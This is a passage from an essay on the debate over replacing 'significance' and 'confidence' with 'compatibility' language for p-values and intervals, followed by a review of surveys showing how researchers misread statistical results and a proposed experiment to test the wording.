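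Amrhein and Greenland ended by asking authors to be open and modest, whatever language they choose. They suggested phrases such as "we here fully report all analyses and all results". If true, such a statement gives readers information that neither "evidence" nor "compatibility" conveys.

### A forum argument in 2026

The dispute over "uncertainty" resumed in *Change the range not the language on confidence intervals* (2026), a discussion on the statistics forum Datamethods. One contributor described a confidence interval as the range of hypotheses under which the study's result would not be unusual, and wanted to call it an uncertainty interval because we aren't confident about any single value in it.

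Greenland answered that "compatibility" is a much weaker word than "certainty" or "support", and that P-values justify only a weak word. His example was a saturated model, which has enough adjustable terms to reproduce the data exactly. Suppose someone tries to predict a shop's ice-cream sales in May, June and August from the number of letters in each month's name. A curve with three adjustable terms can pass exactly through all three points, so the discrepancy is zero and p = 1, even though nobody should believe the model.

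A critic in the discussion agreed about saturated models but drew the opposite conclusion. If even an absurd model can have p = 1, the critic argued, p-values and intervals obviously describe what happens within a model, and "uncertainty" is a fair word for the imprecision of an estimate within it. The critic also doubted that "compatibility" is safer. In ordinary speech, compatible things agree or go well together in a broad sense, but in statistics the word means only that one measure of discrepancy is below a chosen limit. A reader who knows only the ordinary meaning will expect too much. The critic recommended stating the assumptions clearly and specifying whether "uncertainty" refers to random error in the sample, doubt about the model or doubt about cause and effect.

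Greenland replied that statisticians had already tried this. As a student half a century earlier, he had complained that statistics failed to capture uncertainty. His professors told him that everyone knew this, but that statistics did capture the uncertainty "within the model". Researchers kept treating p < 0.05 as near-certainty of an effect and p > 0.05 as near-certainty of none. He then promoted methods that included every important source of bias in the analysis, but these required too much effort and skill for most researchers. He turned next to the more modest project of changing the words.

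Greenland's history is good evidence that the phrase "given the model" doesn't prevent readers from misinterpreting p-values. It is weaker evidence for "compatibility", which is accurate only with the same phrase. He notes that people were already misreading large p-values in the early twentieth century, when Pearson was using the word "compatible". He blames the later spread of such errors on career pressures after the Second World War, and those pressures would also affect authors who write about compatibility. He admits that neither side has experimental evidence about which wording works better.

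### The old dichotomy returns

The table at the start of this section lists the error of treating values outside a compatibility interval as ruled out. Rovetta reports that some authors now make this error a rule, calling values inside the interval compatible with the data and values outside it incompatible. In the side-effect study, this rule would put risk ratios of 0.99 and 1.01 in opposite categories. Rovetta objects that it only renames the familiar division into "accepted" and "rejected".

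Some statisticians think that any vocabulary for p-values will end up relying on thresholds. Hennig (2024), in *Statistical tests in five random research papers of 2024*, points out that p-values vary continuously but words don't. Anyone who describes p-values in words therefore has to switch words at some threshold, perhaps without stating it. Muff and colleagues' five grades have four thresholds. Calling one hypothesis "more compatible" or "less compatible" with the data than another avoids the need for a threshold, but doesn't show whether either hypothesis fits well.

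Hennig also doubts that "significant" does much harm. He looked at five new papers in the journal *Scientific Reports*, four of which contained tests. None used S-values or any other recent alternative to p-values. One paper reported the levels of two enzymes in horses before and after a move from pasture to a paddock. One enzyme hardly changed (p = 0.77), and the other fell by more than half, which the paper called statistically significant (p = 0.0068). In Hennig's view, the tests usefully showed whether each change was "compatible with meaningless random variation". He reads p-values as measures of compatibility and sees no need to give up the word "significant".

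In the newer vocabulary, the horse results would be 0.4 bits and 7.2 bits, and a reader would learn nothing more about the horses. Hennig found mistakes in the papers that no change of vocabulary would have prevented, such as applying a test for independent groups to repeated measurements of the same individuals. But five papers can't show how often "significant" misleads readers elsewhere, especially since Hennig didn't choose them to represent science as a whole.

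Machete (2026) argues in *Statistical Significance Revisited* that reformers who report exact p-values but still treat them as evidence for or against a hypothesis are using "an undisclosed threshold". He adds that calculating a confidence interval also requires choosing a threshold. He is right about the interval, because a 95 percent compatibility interval uses the same 0.05 cutoff as the significance test that reformers want to replace.

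Machete's argument fails for p-values reported on their own. A researcher can publish p = 0.024, or the whole p-value curve, without deciding anything. Anyone who has to act on the result needs a cutoff, but a drug regulator and a patient can choose different ones. Machete would reply that many studies exist to inform a yes-or-no decision, and that the people deciding may need more than an interval.

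### Can data be incompatible with a model?

Rovetta accepts most of Greenland's account but criticizes its terminology. In 2025 he made the same objection as D'Agostini to the word "incompatible". A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row. The probability is 1 in 2^100, so the S-value is 100 bits, but the result doesn't contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the hypothesis is instead that the coin has two heads, a single tail contradicts it, and the p-value is 0 and the S-value infinite.

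He therefore distinguished two kinds of compatibility. A result is logically compatible with a model if the model allows it. Operational compatibility is a judgement analysts make in practice, when they don't know whether the model is true and may take a large discrepancy as a sign of conflict. He still allowed analysts to speak of incompatibility in the operational sense, and he insisted that the distinction was "not trivial semantics", because the words people use for a p-value affect what they do about it.

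Rovetta's 2026 preference for "lower compatibility" in every setting goes against this, as he acknowledges. But logic alone doesn't favour either word. If every possible result is perfectly compatible with the model, "less compatible" is no more accurate than "somewhat incompatible", because both have to mean a degree of fit. His better argument is about usage, since "incompatible" sounds absolute, unlike "less compatible".

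Rovetta supports this with a count of words in titles and abstracts listed since 1926 in PubMed, a database of medical research. Authors often attach words of degree to "significant", as in "highly significant" or "marginally significant". The share of mentions with such a word was about 12 times as high for "significant" as for "insignificant" or "not significant". Rovetta concludes that people understand "insignificant" as the plain absence of significance, not as a matter of degree, and he expects them to read "incompatible" the same way.

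The count measures how medical authors write about significance, so it can't establish what readers understand or how authors use "incompatible", which Rovetta could have counted directly. People do call two flatmates highly incompatible. The difference also has other possible causes. Journals have long recognised grades of significance at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, but none above 0.05. Authors also have a motive to emphasise significant results, and some write "marginally significant" when the p-value is just above 0.05.

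### Surprise

Rafi and Greenland recommended "surprise" along with "compatibility" as a replacement for the traditional terms. Rovetta used "surprise" too, but now advises against using it routinely in clinical research. The word has at least two technical meanings. A result is surprising in information theory if it had a low probability under the model, and in Bayesian statistics if it changes what someone believes. Rovetta's example is a bad footballer who scores with a spectacular overhead kick. The goal is surprising in the first sense, but not in the second if spectators still think he is a bad footballer.

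The danger is greater when authors call a *hypothesis* surprising. Suppose a patient improves markedly after a treatment. Under the background assumptions, this result is much less expected if the treatment does nothing than if it has a large effect, so an author might write that "no effect" is a very surprising hypothesis given the data. Rovetta thinks the phrase is defensible, but a doctor could easily commit the inversion fallacy by taking it to mean that "no effect" is improbable.

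"Compatible" carries some of the same risk. In 2025 Rovetta wrote that compatibility works in both directions: if the data are compatible with a hypothesis, the hypothesis is equally compatible with the data. In 2026 he warned that the second phrase sounds like a verdict on the hypothesis, and he suggested using only the first where confusion would have serious consequences. The word is symmetrical, but the calculation runs in one direction, from an assumed hypothesis to the data. Few readers will notice whether an author mentions the data or the hypothesis first.

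### Acceptability

Rovetta uses "acceptability" for the separate judgement that a model is good enough for some purpose. He now describes S-values as information against the acceptability of a model, where he and others used to write "against the model". He gives the example of a metal detector to show how the consequences of being wrong affect this judgement. Missing a gun is much worse than searching an unarmed person, so even weak information against "this person is unarmed" justifies a search. Similarly, a doctor might dismiss the possibility that a drug causes headaches on 4 bits of information, but would want many more before dismissing a life-threatening allergic reaction.

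Rovetta also imagines a bet that pays $100 if a coin is biased towards heads. If a wrong guess costs nothing, anyone should take the bet without tossing the coin. He suggests that three heads in three tosses might be enough if a wrong guess costs $5, and at least five in five if it costs $100.

These numbers are only illustrations, but they are hard to reconcile. To break even on average, the bettor needs odds of 1 to 20 that the coin is biased when the loss is $5, and even odds when it is $100. If the only alternative to a fair coin is one with two heads, each toss that lands heads doubles the odds of bias, so someone who needed three heads when the loss was $5 would need seven or eight when it was $100. The bettor also needs prior odds, which an S-value doesn't supply.

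When all these quantities are known, the best cutoff follows from a formula. Machete's example is a factory that tests its devices, of which a share φ are good. Rejecting a good device costs P₀ and passing a faulty one costs P₁. Suppose the test scores of good and faulty devices follow bell curves centred on μ₀ and μ₁, with μ₁ the higher, and with the same standard deviation σ. The factory minimises its average cost by rejecting devices that score above

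c = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln[φP₀ / ((1 − φ)P₁)]

If 90 percent of the devices are good, the averages for good and faulty devices are two standard deviations apart, and both errors cost the same, the factory should reject a device when its p-value is below 0.018. If passing a faulty device costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one, the cutoff rises to 0.17. The information required to reject a device then falls from 5.8 bits to 2.5 bits.

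Machete derives a cutoff that depends on how harmful errors would be within the Neyman-Pearson approach, so this idea isn't peculiar to the compatibility account. He also notes that it has limited use where nobody can agree on the harm, as with a mistaken conclusion about global warming. Rovetta thinks most single studies are in a similar position, and that researchers should describe how well their data fit various hypotheses and leave acceptability to people who can consider all the research together. A separate word for that later judgement is useful, because "reject the hypothesis" can mean either that the data fit it badly or that someone should stop relying on it.

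### Three meanings of "mere relabelling"

The objection that "compatibility" only relabels p-values may mean that the compatibility account changes no numbers, that it permits the same conclusions as before, or that readers don't change their behavior.

The claim that "compatibility" only relabels p-values is nearly correct with respect to the numbers. The exception is a hypothesis that covers a range of values, for which Greenland's p-value can differ from the Neyman-Pearson one.

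Whether "compatibility" changes the conclusions a researcher can draw depends on which reading of the p-value it replaces. Someone who follows Neyman and Pearson may reject "no effect" when p is below 0.05 and say that such rejections are rarely wrong if the background assumptions hold. On the unconditional reading that Greenland and Rafi recommend, the same p-value counts only against the whole model, so the researcher needs a separate argument that the study was sound before concluding that a drug works. Nor can the researcher claim that 95 percent of intervals contain the true value unless the study's design justifies it. The compatibility account therefore permits fewer conclusions than the Neyman-Pearson reading.

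The difference from Fisher is much smaller, since he already treated p-values as matters of degree and questioned his background assumptions. A careful error statistician who checks the assumptions before rejecting anything would also reach many of Greenland's conclusions. In the forum discussion, Greenland described his proposal as a "not-so-radical step" back to the more modest treatments that came before Neyman.

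The new name doesn't impose these limits by itself. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes the interval as a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and then explains separately that the 95 percent is a property of the method over many repetitions. These two ideas are consistent. But an author who writes "compatibility interval" and is still 95 percent confident that it contains the true value has only changed the term.

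Finding out whether the wording changes how readers behave would take experiments that describe the same result to different readers in different words. This is a question about psychology, so we can't answer it by arguing about the ordinary meaning of "compatible", "uncertain" or "surprising".

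## How researchers read p-values in practice

Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how people interpret statistical results, almost always using the traditional vocabulary of significance and confidence. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 such studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians. Misreadings were common in every kind of group. The questions varied too much between studies to calculate an overall error rate.

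### Reading p as the probability of a hypothesis

For a book published in 1986, Michael Oakes told 70 academic psychologists that a treated and an untreated group had differed on some task, with p = 0.01. He then asked whether each of these statements was true:

- The result absolutely disproves the null hypothesis.
- It absolutely proves the researcher's own hypothesis.
- It gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true.
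- It allows one to deduce the probability that the researcher's hypothesis is true.
- It gives the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis would be a mistake.
- If the experiment were repeated many times, 99 percent of the results would be significant.

All six are false, but between 60 and 86 percent of the psychologists accepted each of the three most popular. The last statement is far too optimistic. For the Cochrane trials with p-values between 0.005 and 0.01, van Zwet and colleagues estimated that an identical repeat would give a significant result in the same direction only 48 percent of the time.

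Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, put the same statements to 113 people at German universities. All 44 students accepted at least one of them, as did 35 of the 39 psychologists who didn't teach statistics and 24 of the 30 instructors who did.

These totals may make people look more confused than they are, because someone guessing would judge all six statements correctly only about once in 64 attempts. A list with no true statement may also tempt people to accept a false one. But when Oakes added the correct interpretation to the list, people accepted it only about 11 percent of the time and still accepted two false statements on average, according to Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*.

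In the Swedish survey *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022) described a significant result with p = 0.024 and asked respondents what they could conclude from the test about the null hypothesis. The survey distinguished the belief that the test proves something about the hypothesis from the belief that it gives the hypothesis's probability.

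| Answer | Doctoral students (75) | Statisticians and epidemiologists (64) |
|---|---|---|
| It proves that the null hypothesis is not true | 24% | 9% |
| It shows that the null hypothesis is improbable | 53% | 73% |
| Neither (the correct answer) | 23% | 17% |

The statisticians were less likely to claim proof but more likely to commit the inversion fallacy. A second question was the same but concerned the researcher's own hypothesis, and only about one person in nine answered both correctly. Only 139 of the roughly 900 people sent the survey answered these questions, so the exact shares may not be typical.

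Some of those who chose "improbable" may have meant only that they would now doubt the null hypothesis, which can be reasonable if it was already doubtful. Prior plausibility may also have affected the answers in this survey. Just before these questions, a random half of the participants had interpreted a trial of a homeopathic remedy, while the others had read the same text about an unnamed new treatment. In the homeopathy group, 17 percent answered both questions correctly, compared with 6 percent of the others (p = 0.036, or 4.8 bits). Perhaps reading about homeopathy reminded them that a small p-value can't make an implausible claim probable. But this was one of 21 comparisons in the survey, and only 16 people got both answers right.

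### Reading a large p-value as no effect

The opposite mistake is to treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no effect. In *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing to estimation*, Berner and Amrhein (2022) looked for this mistake in 48 randomly chosen research papers from the 2020 volume of the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. Of the 41 papers that described a non-significant result in words, 26 (63 percent) included at least one claim of no effect or no difference.

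One paper described some estimates as "uncorrelated" when their correlation was 0.258, with p = 0.472. If the p-value came from the usual test for a correlation, the sample size was about ten. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −0.44 to 0.76, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

Thirty-five of the 41 papers described at least one non-significant result acceptably, so at least 20 contained both acceptable and unacceptable wording. Their authors may have known the difference and written "no effect" as shorthand, but readers couldn't tell. Berner and Amrhein also distinguished between very similar phrases, accepting "no difference was found" but not "no difference was observed", because the papers' own tables usually showed some difference. Amrhein is a leading supporter of compatibility language, and the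 sample came from one journal. However, Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2006 review with a similar finding, in which more than half of the sampled articles treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

Blake McShane and David Gal tested whether the significance threshold affects how researchers interpret results. In two sets of experiments, with 376 and 257 authors from leading journals, they changed the p-value in a study summary but kept the observed results the same. Researchers drew different conclusions depending on which side of the threshold the p-value fell, even when asked only about the people in the study, whose results were in the summary. Lytsy and colleagues doubt that all of these answers were mistakes. The study compared two drugs, so some researchers may have thought they were being asked whether one drug had worked better for those patients, and a p-value is relevant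 to that question.

### Misreading intervals

Reformers have long recommended confidence intervals to prevent these errors. Hoekstra and colleagues tested whether psychologists understand these intervals. They described a professor who reports a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and asked the psychologists which of six statements follow logically from it. The researchers counted all six as false.

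| Statement | First-year students who accepted it (442) | Researchers who accepted it (118) |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 38% |
| The probability that the true mean equals 0 is below 5% | 55% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true mean equals 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73% | 86% |
| There is a 95% probability that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 59% |
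| We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
| If we repeated the experiment over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 58% |

The researchers accepted 3.45 statements on average. The first-year students, who hadn't yet studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the rest.

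García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, objected that the students could not answer "I don't know", so their answers showed willingness to agree rather than misunderstanding. They also argued that not all six statements are wrong. Many textbooks teach the fifth almost word for word, so a researcher who accepts it may only be repeating what a teacher said. The fourth is the most clearly wrong, and 59 percent of the researchers accepted it.

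García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana repeated the survey in Madrid with two extra statements that they considered correct. One extra statement described the data as compatible with a true mean inside the professor's interval. First-year students accepted the extra statements about as readily as the original six, while master's students, who had studied inference, accepted the extra ones more readily. This is weak evidence for the compatibility wording, because the comparison combines that statement with the other extra one, which gives the claim about the mean a 0.95 probability of being true. Other statisticians dispute that the second statement is correct. The result also shows only that trained students accept "compatible" as a description of an interval, not what they would conclude from a paper that used the word.

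Researchers also expect too much agreement between a confidence interval and later studies. Geoff Cumming and colleagues surveyed researchers, and many thought that about 95 percent of repeat studies would give an average inside the original 95 percent interval. The correct figure is about 83 percent, because the repeat has its own random error. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which is only 1.96/√2, or 1.39, of these standard deviations.

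### What a change of presentation has achieved

Confidence intervals seem to reduce one error, which is taking a non-significant result to mean "no effect". In Fiona Fidler's research with Australian students, 39 percent made this error when they saw the result as a significance test, but only 13 percent did when they saw it as a confidence interval. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since Hoekstra and colleagues cite about 30 percent for intervals, from a published part of the same research.

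For *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, Lyu and colleagues (2018) showed Chinese students and researchers two broadly consistent studies, varying the format between participants. Only about a third of those who saw confidence intervals recognized that the studies were consistent, compared with a fifth or fewer of those who saw significance tests. In the same survey, 93 percent made at least one mistake about what a confidence interval means, and 99 percent made at least one about p-values.

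How readers interpret a confidence interval may matter more than whether they see one. Melissa Coulson and colleagues showed published researchers two studies with similar results, only one of which was significant. Of the researchers who saw intervals and interpreted them without mentioning significance, 95 percent recognised that the results were similar, compared with 40 percent of those who mentioned it. This fits the advice, based on the compatibility account, to stop checking whether an interval includes zero. But the researchers chose their own way of interpreting the intervals, and those who didn't mention significance may simply have understood statistics better.

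In a study of 66 doctoral students, intervals led to fewer errors overall than p-values did, but a sudden drop in confidence at the 0.05 threshold was more common with intervals, contrary to what the experimenters expected.

The evidence that the word "significant" misleads people is better. Anton Kühberger and colleagues asked 214 psychology students to estimate the size of an effect when they knew little more than whether it was significant. The students assumed that significant effects were large and non-significant ones negligible. In another survey, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical importance. These findings support the case for dropping "significant", but they don't show that "compatible" would mislead people less.

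Statisticians are divided about how to reduce misinterpretation. In *Interpretation of statistical findings in randomised trials*, a survey of statisticians, 72 percent thought that reporting confidence intervals had helped, but only 20 percent were sure that leaving out p-values would help.

### Adoption in journals

Few authors have taken up the new vocabulary. All 48 papers in Berner and Amrhein's sample called results "significant" or "non-significant". Many were probably written before the 2019 appeal in *Nature* could have had much effect, but later evidence of change is also weak. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites a count of biomedical papers up to 2025. Among papers that report p-values, the share with at least one p-value of 0.05 or below has stayed between 94 and 98 percent since 1998. This measures which results authors report rather than how they describe them, but it suggests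 that the threshold still matters to them.

Some of the visible uses of the compatibility account come from its supporters. In *p-Values and confidence intervals as compatibility measures*, Rovetta, Piretta and Mansournia (2025) re-examined in terms of compatibility the conclusions of papers published in *The Lancet Regional Health – Southeast Asia*.

An article by Hawkins and Samuels in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, was a more notable success. Rafi and Greenland had earlier criticised *JAMA* for requiring authors to sort their results into two categories. Hawkins and Samuels instead used compatibility intervals to explain what readers can learn from a non-significant result. Greenland welcomed the article but objected to its last sentence, in which Hawkins and Samuels promised an understanding of the values "best supported by the data". In *We should only let data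 speak for themselves when they have learned*, he calls this the support fallacy, a variation on the inversion fallacy.

Hawkins and Samuels's example compared 50 patients with 52, without random assignment. The interval for the ratio ran from 0.43 to 2.98, so the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of more than half to an almost threefold increase. Greenland accepted that "supported" might do little harm in a perfect randomised trial, but thought it could mislead readers of a comparison like this one. He thought people were as tempted to turn compatibility into support as to read a p-value as the probability of no effect. This is only one case, but Hawkins and Samuels had a whole article to explain the idea, and most authors who adopt the term will have only a sentence to do so.

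Earlier reforms suggest that authors need continued pressure from editors. Geoffrey Loftus, who edited the psychology journal *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, urged authors to show error bars and avoid significance tests. According to Hoekstra and colleagues, his policy worked for a time but had little lasting effect.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of compatibility wording, S-values or p-value curves against standard reporting. Lytsy and colleagues searched for research up to August 2025, and none of the 55 studies they list is such a test. Rafi and Greenland conceded in 2019 that there was "scant empirical evidence" that any reform, theirs included, would improve reporting unless editors and reviewers enforced it. Greenland admitted the same in February 2026, in *Change the range not the language on confidence intervals*, and advised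 caution about relying on reasoning and anecdotes until someone ran controlled studies.

Berner and Amrhein give an invented result that would suit such a study. The average weight gain is 5.0 grams, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 1.5 grams to a gain of 11.5, and p = 0.13. They want authors to stop calling this a non-significant increase and to report the range of values most compatible with the data, given the statistical model. That advice changes the vocabulary and adds the interval at the same time, so if readers did better with the new sentence, nobody would know which change had helped. An experiment would need to assign researchers at random to versions that differ in one respect:

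| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Significance | A non-significant gain of 5.0 grams (p = 0.13) |
| Confidence | A gain of 5.0 grams, 95 percent confidence interval −1.5 to 11.5 |
| Compatibility | A gain of 5.0 grams, 95 percent compatibility interval −1.5 to 11.5 |
| S-value | A gain of 5.0 grams, with 2.9 bits of information against no change |
| Curve | A graph of the p-value for every possible gain |

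The second and third versions differ only in one word, so comparing them would test the effect of the name alone. The experimenters would ask everyone the same questions. Two would be whether the study showed that there was no effect and how probable it is that the true gain is zero (which can't be worked out from the result alone). The others would be whether a gain of 8 grams fits the data better than no gain (it does, with a p-value of 0.37) and whether the study has ruled out a gain of 12 grams (it hasn't). The question about 8 grams would be a good test of the curve, because in one study a third of students thought that every value in an interval was equally likely. The experimenters could also ask readers to summarise the result in their own words, to check for Greenland's support fallacy.

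The unconditional reading of p-values also needs testing. The experimenters could tell half of the readers of each version that the scales may have been faulty, then see which wording made those readers most likely to take this into account.

The number of participants needed depends on how much the wording affects readers' conclusions. If it cut the share of people who concluded "no effect" from 39 percent to 13 percent, as intervals did in Fidler's research, about 45 readers of each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. Detecting a fall from 39 to 29 percent with the same probability would take about 350 readers of each version. The experimenters would also have to retest people some months later, because an unfamiliar phrase may make readers careful only until they get used to it.
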